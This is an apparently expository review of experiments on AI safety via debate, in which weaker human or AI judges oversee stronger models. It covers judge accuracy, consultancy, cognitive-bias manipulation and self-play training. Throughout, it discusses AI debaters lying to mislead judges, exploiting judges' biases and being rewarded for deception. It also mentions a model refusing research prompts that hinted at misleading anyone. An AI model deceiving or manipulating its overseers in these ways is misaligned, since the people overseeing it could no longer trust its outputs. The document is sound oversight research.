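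Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked correct. They didn't tell judges to punish every lie as harshly as possible, because honest debaters also make mistakes. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes went wrong, for example when an honest debater had misread the story, and at least once an honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help.

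The experiment also compared human debaters with GPT-4, keeping people as judges throughout.

| Debaters | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New characters quoted per round | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 4.2 |

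GPT-4 was a weak debater in several respects. In debates, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. Judges also gave it an average of 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

GPT-4 was also bad at lying. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggested that judges can spot a dishonest consultant by a clumsy lie, but have no equally clear sign that a consultant is honest. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have contributed to its poor lying.

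Michael and colleagues concluded that greater skill makes debate better and consultancy worse. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised average accuracy by 6 percentage points in debate and lowered it by 6 in consultancy, but neither change is statistically significant. A rough test that treats the sessions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.15 for whether skill affects the two protocols differently. The finding that GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies is also uncertain, because with so few sessions, debate could have been anywhere from 10 points ahead to 14 behind.

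GPT-4's honesty advantage is more encouraging for a designer worried about weak debaters. In a debate between one true answer and one false one, this advantage is the judge's accuracy minus the judge's error rate. It was 56 points for GPT-4 debaters and 68 for human debaters. GPT-4 was well short of competent at this task, but judges still chose the true answer much more often than the false one. In the earlier model, GPT-4's weakness as a critic would lower d, the rate at which debaters find flaws, but its weakness as a liar would lower b, the advantage that false answers get from being plausible. The honesty advantage could be much smaller for a model that learned to lie before it learned to quote.

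Honest debaters also lost some debates through their own mistakes. The judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong, and in 46% of these the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made, and in 33% the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Some debates had more than one problem. Requiring one more round when a judge tries to stop this early would be an easy fix, and it would also suit weak debaters, who may need a second attempt to state an objection properly.

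### Why the result changed

The 2023 experiments had more practised debaters and longer exchanges than those of 2022, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't read the story. No experiment varied these differences one at a time. Human debaters don't seem to be necessary for debate to help judges, because *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that people were right 88% of the time after debates between language models, compared with 60% for a naive baseline.

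The comparisons also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with the same quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with a single advocate who was lying half the time. They had no condition in which judges saw only quotations. Arguments may therefore have added little in both experiments, and judges may have benefited mainly from seeing evidence that two opponents had each chosen.

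Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the one-turn experiment, quotations from both sides raised accuracy by about 5 points on the questions described above, and adding the arguments did not raise it further. In the later experiment, judges saw more of the story in human consultancies than in human debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%) but were less accurate, so the amount of evidence can't explain the difference, but who chose the evidence might. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

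On the other hand, the debaters chose quotations to answer each other and the judge's questions, so the effect of the quotations is hard to separate from that of the arguments. Michael and colleagues also pointed out that an opponent's failure to rebut a claim is evidence for it, which would explain why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants. A designer could cheaply test how much the arguments add by showing new judges only the quotations from finished debates. If these judges do as well as those who read everything, a weak debater mainly needs to learn to find evidence, which is probably easier than learning to argue.

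### What hiding a text leaves out

Hiding a text from the judge is a good way to test whether an opponent can keep a liar from quoting selectively, and whether judges stop too soon or miss a rebuttal. It also easily meets most of the 2019 conditions. The answer is in the story, the judge can trust the quotations, and the story is far too long to quote in full. Since the stories are fiction, judges can rarely guess the answer from what they already know. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving the correct answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

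But these judges understood the concepts and lacked only the text. In terms of the earlier model, hiding a text mostly tests whether debaters find flaws, because the judges are fairly likely to accept a real objection once they hear it. Judges who lack the concepts may not accept it, as happened in the physics debates.

A designer can find out whether judges lack information or understanding by showing some of them the decisive evidence without any arguments. If most of them then choose correctly, they were only missing information. If they are still guessing, they don't understand the evidence, and success on hidden stories is weak evidence of how they would do with a debate.

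*nyu code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt by researchers at New York University to test judges who had never programmed. The judges saw the same short program, input and two possible outputs as the debaters, and had to decide which output was correct. The judges could also search the web. The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo argued about easier programs in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the second.

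The researchers then dropped the project because the debaters were too weak. On easy programs, the models couldn't argue convincingly for a wrong output, and on harder ones they made too many mistakes on either side. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. Judges did so well with a single consultant, who was wrong half the time, that the researchers decided the test wasn't valid. They wanted to know whether people could withstand an expert capable of fooling them, and the models weren't capable enough to play that role. They said they did not count this as evidence against debate.

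This problem will affect any test of judges that relies on weak debaters. If a false argument fails, the judge may have seen through it or the debater may have made it badly, and the verdict is the same either way. Running consultancies alongside debates helps separate these explanations, because if a consultant arguing alone for a false answer rarely succeeds, high accuracy in debate shows little about the judges. Both models are now more than two years old, and a current model might well argue for a wrong output more convincingly.

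The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting fewer than one website per session on average. A commenter suggested that the judges could ask both debaters what to search for to check their claims. This would probably help most when the honest debater is weak, because that debater may know where the evidence is but be unable to explain it.

### Judges who already believe something

Most people already have opinions on real questions, unlike the judges who were asked about obscure science fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges whose prior beliefs were either mainstream or sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy hurt judges with mainstream beliefs the most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, because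 people who start out mostly right have more correct answers that a single, possibly wrong adviser can talk them out of. In debate, the same group improved from 64.2% to 71.1%.

Carro and colleagues studied this in more detail in October 2026, with 507 people and ten topics in science and technology. The debaters had no hidden text and argued from what they knew, so the study tested a kind of capability gap that experiments with hidden stories don't.

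To separate the effect of the debate from what judges already thought, the researchers first asked each judge a general question about the topic. For example, a judge might correctly believe that supersonic aircraft have existed, or wrongly believe that they never have. About half of the judges in each condition started with the mistaken belief. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research, and rated their confidence. They chose again after reading a debate over those two statements. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. Each person judged only one debate, so their verdict couldn't be influenced by an earlier one.

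Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition (p = .028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. This suggests that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the effect is probably smaller than 16 points because the debate group started unusually low. The other four groups scored between 50.5% and 52.0% before reading anything, so part of the rise may be due to bad luck in the debate group's first answers. The 17-point lead for false statements used in the earlier model also came from this group, and the lead across all five groups was only 1 or 2 points.

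The second reason is that the groups were small. The percentages imply that there were about 92 judges in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups of that size, the difference between their final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.24 on a simple test).

Three other groups also read debates, and all of them became more accurate. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from about 49% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped than the main group's result alone. The honesty advantage was about 17 points, compared with 68 when people debated hidden stories. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the smaller advantage is that judges of the hidden stories could rely on verified quotations, while these judges had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe.

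In another group, judges read a debate and then answered a question on the same general topic that the debate hadn't covered. For example, someone who had read about US policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, similar to the main group's, which Carro and colleagues took as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. That reading is generous, since the result is also consistent with guessing (95% interval: 49% to 67%).

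Combining several judges helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped judges and took a majority vote after the debate, groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident judges counted for more. This is close to the expected result, since three judges who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes will reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time. As Irving and Askell had pointed out, voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each of the three is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

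Confident judges were also right more often. Across the main group and one of the discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A designer could reward debaters only when the judge is confident, but this would discard over 70% of the verdicts. But even judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran. Training on confident verdicts would also reward debaters for making judges feel sure, which a good liar can also do.

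The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* contrasts people with AI judges, but debate significantly helped some AI judges and harmed others. When the researchers gave them no belief to adopt, the larger AI judges were right about 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. They had much less room to improve than people who started near 50%, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better at judging arguments. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

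### Persuasion unrelated to the answer

Judges can also respond to how a debater presents an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with 369 people. Each person read one debate about a short detective mystery, without having read the story, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side's presentation was designed to exploit one of four well-known cognitive biases. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right.

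Presentation shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study couldn't show that any one was stronger than another.

The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of a randomly chosen attempt. But training also selects for whatever works, and it would use the actual judge's verdicts to do so. The study didn't test whether debaters learn these techniques in training or how large the effect becomes if they do.

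If only dishonest debaters used such techniques, true answers would win 8.6 points less often and false answers 8.6 points more often, which would lower the honesty advantage by about 17 points. That is as large as the whole advantage in the debates run by Carro and colleagues, though the two studies used different tasks. In self-play, both sides are the same model and would probably learn the same techniques, so the effects might largely cancel out. But debaters would still earn rewards for presentation, which a weak debater may find much easier to improve than its ability to find flaws.

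Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and they voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising manipulation may protect people from it. However, the judges were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had just voted against it. A test that warns some judges in advance and not others would show which explanation is right.

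The order in which the debaters spoke seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the experiments described earlier on debaters' own beliefs, which used language models, the second speaker had the advantage. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so the culprit may simply have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accuser spoke first. Neither result is a reason to have debaters take turns when they could write simultaneously.

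Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The first group may have been more careful, or may have read stories with clearer clues. Still, a protocol could ask judges to name the evidence behind their verdicts, which would take little time. The designer could then also see whether an honest debater lost because it never produced the decisive evidence or because the judge ignored it.

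## How well weaker AI judges do

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges instead, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. With AI judges, researchers can also easily control the gap in ability between judge and debaters, by using some judges slightly weaker than the debaters and others much weaker.

### How AI judges differ from people

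*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives results for both kinds of judge on questions about hidden stories.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and the AI judge, but consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for the AI judge. An experiment with only the AI judge would therefore have overstated debate's advantage over consultancy for people, showing 22 points instead of 10.

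AI judges may be too willing to believe a consultant, an AI that argues for an answer with no opponent. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge believes the consultant equally often whether its answer is true or false, and the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge is right only half the time. The speaker's group later trained a better-calibrated judge.

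AI judges also have their own biases. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than in other protocols. Their Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested, possibly because models prefer writing from their own family. However, AI judges may not share people's misconceptions about a subject, and the larger models in Carro and colleagues' comparison did not.

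### With and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate with AI judges. In three of their tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't: a story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a graduate-level science question. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These covered school mathematics, formal logic, college exams, popular misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Each question had two possible answers.

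Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously and using at most 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four drafts of every argument, and the same model picked the most persuasive. Researchers use this method, called best-of-N sampling (here N = 4), as a substitute for training a stronger debater because it takes less compute. The weakest judge was Gemma 7B. The others were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were roughly equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All of these models are more than two years old.

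When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own, except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than on its own. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge's unaided answer mostly disappeared:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues thought it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.
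- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. It was as capable as the debaters, so they had little to teach it.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but could follow them. A modest p-value for one judge out of four is weak evidence that debate helped. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

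As with human judges, the benefit may come more from quotations than from arguments. Kenton and colleagues note that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges did better when they saw only the verified quotations than when they also saw the arguments. Most protocols for overseeing advanced AI won't have a tool that can verify a debater's evidence this way.

To see why debates failed even with nothing hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues read 24 in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge failed because it made errors of logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't use it. In the earlier model's terms, *d*, the rate at which debaters find flaws, was reasonably high in these cases, but *r*, the rate at which the judge accepts real objections,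 was too low. Of the 12 about popular misconceptions, 6 involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater could interpret in its own favour.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges followed their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the debate. They also suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to these models because developers had trained them mainly to answer questions.

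### Assigned and open debate

In those tests, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so half of the answers were wrong however capable the debaters were. But models trained to be honest may argue badly for an answer they can see is false, as researchers at New York University found in *nyu code debates update postmortem*. An assigned wrong answer also differs from a real mistake, which a debater usually makes on a harder-than-average question.

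Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would give anyway and the other has to oppose it. They reused the assigned debates, treating the debater whose assigned answer matched its own as having chosen it, and did the same for consultancy. The chosen answer was correct on 88% of questions with hidden articles, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

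With consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. With debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. A designer who looks only at judge accuracy could easily miss this difference. Suppose the agent is right 84% of the time, and a judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge is correct in 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or 77%, of cases. Suppose a judge in debate accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. That judge is correct in 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.6, or also 77%, of cases. Apart from the 84%, these numbers are invented. The honesty advantage is zero in consultancy and 40 points in debate, so only debate would reward the agent for being right.

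Judges also accepted more wrong answers from consultants who chose their answer than from consultants who were assigned one. Kenton and colleagues attributed this to the questions being harder when consultants chose wrong answers. A test that assigns wrong answers may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch mistakes in training.

### When both debaters are wrong

When a question has only two possible answers, one debater in open debate always argues for the correct one. When debaters write their own solutions, both can be wrong, and weak debaters often will be. Elasky and Nakasako tested this in February 2026 with programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. In one format, a critic responded to a single proposer's solution. In the other, two proposers each defended a solution,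 and the judge could accept both or reject both.

Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, matched it in 4 and beat it in 1. In nearly every condition, judges did as well or better when they saw only the proposed solutions, without any speeches. Seeing a stronger model's solution had helped the judges, but hearing arguments about it had not.

The worst results came from debates about programming between two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were accurate 11% of the time with debate and 62% with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had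 given after seeing only the solutions, and 76% of those changes made the verdict less accurate.

Better arguments helped in some cases. When GPT-5-mini debated a critic about the visual puzzles, best-of-4 sampling raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only condition in which debate beat consultancy. On the programming problems, where the models usually had the right solution, best-of-4 helped consultancy slightly more than debate in the single-proposer format. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant benefit from best-of-4 in their debates, so its value seems to depend on the task.

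The researchers later recognised a flaw in the two-proposer format. If the judge grades each proposer only on its own solution, neither has a reason to attack the other's. The format's results are therefore a warning about that reward rule as well as about credulous judges.

The programming problems were also unreliable. Of the 1,140 in the original collection, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Cleaning them up raised measured judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points. When a judge fails, a designer should check the answer key before concluding that the judge is at fault, especially if the debaters keep objecting to the same question.

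### Using verdicts as reward labels

The same researchers, joined by Naman Goyal, got better results three months later with stronger models and harder problems. After an exchange between a proposer and a critic, in the open format described earlier, the judge marked the proposer's solution right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues treated each verdict as a reward label and checked it against program tests or known solutions. They compared this setup with open consultancy and with showing the judge only the solution.

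They measured verdicts by macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. On the visual puzzles, a judge that accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics in a June update, and all the scores below come from that update.

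| Subject | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
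| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues counted five of these eight rows as gains over consultancy. But consultancy misled the judges in mathematics, so a gain over it there is weaker evidence that debate helps. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate avoided the harm done by consultancy but didn't improve on the solution alone. Debate did clearly better than the solution alone in the first three rows, slightly better in one mathematics row, and about the same or worse in the rest.

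The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions reduced the Qwen3.5-122B pair's gain over consultancy in programming from 14.0 to 7.3 points, though it remained statistically significant. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic didn't eliminate the gap on these problems, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

As a commenter objected, macro-F1 can in principle rise merely because a judge accepts fewer solutions. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain in programming. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, which random guessing cannot raise above 50%.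 For the same pair, balanced accuracy in programming rose by 14.3 points. The honesty advantage changes by twice as much as balanced accuracy, so it rose by about 29 points. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 7.6 points because most solutions were right.

Debate helped in the May experiments where the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since every debater had that advantage, including those whose debates didn't help the judge.

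It is less clear how the judges used a good critic. Where debate helped, between 91% and 100% of correct verdicts after a full debate included the judge's own check of the solution. With gpt-oss, only 31% did, compared with 82% after consultancy. These figures cover only correct verdicts, and judges may have checked less when they were wrong. In the June update, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time, although critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions.

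A judge that copies a better critic produces good labels as long as the critic tries to be accurate. These critics had no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer, so the same commenter called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. If training rewarded the critic for convincing the judge, a judge that copied it would have little protection against misleading critiques. The critic described earlier, which learned to condemn every proposal, shows how this can go wrong.

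### Letting the models settle the disagreement

If the judge is too weak to follow an argument, the debaters could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this on difficult exam questions that two models answered differently, one of them correctly. In each turn, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the premise or step they disagree about), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers.

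| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate raised the accuracy of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, from 19.6% to 49.2%, but only by narrowing their options to two. A judge that picked at random between the two debaters' answers would have been right 50% of the time.

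Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and exam. It did so by making the judge almost irrelevant, since the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. On average, a judge would have done slightly better by always trusting the stronger model.

A real overseer may not know which model is stronger. In a second test, the researchers balanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% accuracy across the 12 combinations, compared with 42% for debate, so the discussion itself moved the models towards the truth. It failed on the hardest exam with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where accuracy was about 35% and the model with the right answer often gave it up.

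The researchers also used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to compare judges of different strengths. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Each figure is an average over only three exams. With the other two models, disagreement resolution won by 8 to 27.5 points with every judge, so its advantage isn't limited to the weakest judges.

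The method assumes both models are honestly looking for the answer. If training rewarded them for agreeing on an answer the judge accepts, they could be rewarded for almost any answer, because this judge accepts nearly everything they agree on.

### Changing the judge or the debaters

Most of these experiments either change the judge and the debaters together or change only one of them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tested 13 models in both roles. They used the Elo system from chess to rate each model separately as a judge and as a debater, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

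Models with higher general ratings were better judges on questions about misconceptions, hidden stories and formal logic, but they were not better at misleading a judge when they debated. On a fourth set of questions, about Wikipedia articles, a model's rating made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand more capable debaters. It also means replacing weak debaters with strong ones did little to help the judge. Kenton and colleagues found a small benefit from stronger debaters, mainly when the article was hidden and the judge depended on them for information. Both results are uncertain, and Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set. A stronger judge also knows more answers before it reads a debate, so its higher rating doesn't necessarily mean it is better at evaluating arguments.

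They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were rated 400 points above the first overseer, with other models in between if that helped. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for detecting hidden flaws in code. A judge that guesses wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is almost no oversight. The debate figure is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart.

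### When a debate adds something

The studies used very different baselines, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Judge | Debaters | Task | Gap | Baseline | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Weaker language model | Stronger language models | Hidden stories | Information | Judge alone | Better, 76% against 48% |
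| Kenton and colleagues | Four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hidden articles | Information | Judge without the article | Better for all but the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | The same four | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Capability, none for the strongest judge | Judge alone | Better for one judge, unclear for one, worse for two |
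| Engels and colleagues | 13 models | The same 13 | Four sets of questions | Varied | Other pairings | Judge's ability mattered, debaters' did not |
| Elasky and Nakasako | GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B | Programming, visual puzzles | Capability | Consultancy | Worse in 11 of 16 conditions |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models, from Qwen3-4B to Opus 4.5 | Five stronger models | Programming, visual puzzles, mathematics | Capability | Open consultancy | Better in 5 of 8 combinations |
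| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-4B | Two pairs of stronger models | Disputed exam questions | Capability | Double consultancy | Worse, 49.2% against 57.0% |

A designer should compare debate with the judge working alone and with the judge seeing only the proposed answer. The first comparison shows whether the whole setup helps the judge. The second shows whether the arguments themselves help, because a stronger model's answer is informative even if nobody defends it. Beating consultancy, where the judge hears from only one advocate, isn't enough, because a lone advocate can make the judge perform worse than having no advocate.

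By this standard, debate between AI systems has helped AI judges in two situations: when the debaters had text that the judge couldn't read, and when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge could use what the critic pointed out. A judge's own checking helps only if the judge can do it competently. When the weak judges in the 2026 experiments did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

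A useful debate can look harmful if the judge already knows most of the answers. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 90% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so its accuracy without debate is 95%. Debate then raises its accuracy on the unknown questions from 50% to 80%, but leads it to give wrong answers to 5% of the questions it knew. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 93.5%, even though the debate helped a great deal on the only questions where the judge needed help.

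The judge's knowledge can also make weak debaters look competent, because the judge rejects false answers even when the opponent misses the flaw. Honest debaters lose this advantage once the questions are too hard for the judge.

To avoid both errors, a designer can ask the judge each question several times before any debate and report debate results separately for the questions it can't answer reliably. Keeping only the questions the judge got wrong on a single try would not work, because a judge that guesses between two answers will get about half of them right on a second try without help.

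## Training debaters from weak to strong

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters' skill stayed fixed. During training it changes constantly, and every verdict influences which arguments the debaters try next. A protocol that works with the initial debaters may therefore fail as training changes them.

### What self-play supplies

Irving and colleagues imagined a training run that starts with two random agents. At first, either agent can beat the other by playing slightly better than random. Once one improves, the other has to improve too. Self-play therefore removes the need to design a curriculum, because the opponent gets harder to beat at about the rate that the agent learns. The method had already worked well in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2.

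Debate differs from Go at the start of such a run. The rules of Go determine a winner even if both players move at random, so the slightly better player earns the reward. A judge who reads two incoherent speeches has little to go on except their length and tone. Radhakrishnan (2023) reports in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that models in earlier attempts at Anthropic failed to engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for several rounds. He shortened the debate to one opening statement from each side instead of trying to train models through that stage.

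Self-play also keeps the debaters matched in strength. When Radhakrishnan paired debaters of unequal strength, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one defended the true answer. Training the judge reduced this dependence but didn't remove it.

Sharing weights gives both debaters the same knowledge, but it doesn't make their tasks equally hard. If one debater solves a problem and the other criticises the solution, the same model may learn to criticise persuasively long before it learns to solve the problem, or the other way round.

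Debates between equally strong debaters also don't show whether a model is improving. If two copies of a model play by symmetrical rules, each wins half the time whether they are both weak or both strong. To measure progress, a designer has to have the current model debate against checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training.

### Forgetting how to expose lies

Irving and colleagues worried that training might go in cycles. Both agents learn to be honest and, along the way, to point out flaws. Once neither agent lies, they forget how to expose lies. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while.

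As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a critic objects to every answer and only 1% of answers are false. As in the earlier model, the critic finds 60% of flaws, and the judge accepts 80% of real objections and 30% of spurious ones. In 1,000 debates, the critic wins about 5 times with a real objection and 298 times with a spurious one. Training then rewards spurious objections about 60 times as often as real ones, so the critic may well get worse at finding flaws. If its flaw-finding rate falls far enough, the honesty advantage turns negative, meaning that lying again earns more reward than honesty.

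The usual remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from different stages of training. If a fifth of the debates are against saved agents that lie half the time, a thousand debates contain about 108 false answers instead of 10, which gives the critic much more practice. Irving and colleagues warned that a pool doesn't always prevent cycles and isn't always needed. The first version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a pool, but later versions did not.

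A pool also contains only the lies that earlier agents told. An agent that returns to lying after more training may lie better, and a critic that has practiced only against clumsy liars may not be prepared for it. A pool does not help if the early agents never lied well. GPT-4, for example, did not lie well when people judged it.

A designer can instead assign one debater the wrong answer, so that every debate contains a falsehood. Radhakrishnan did this, and so did *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Because their debaters always had a lie to rebut, neither experiment tests whether the cycle occurs. The model also spends half its training learning to defend false answers, a drawback the 2018 rules avoid.

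### Stronger sampling

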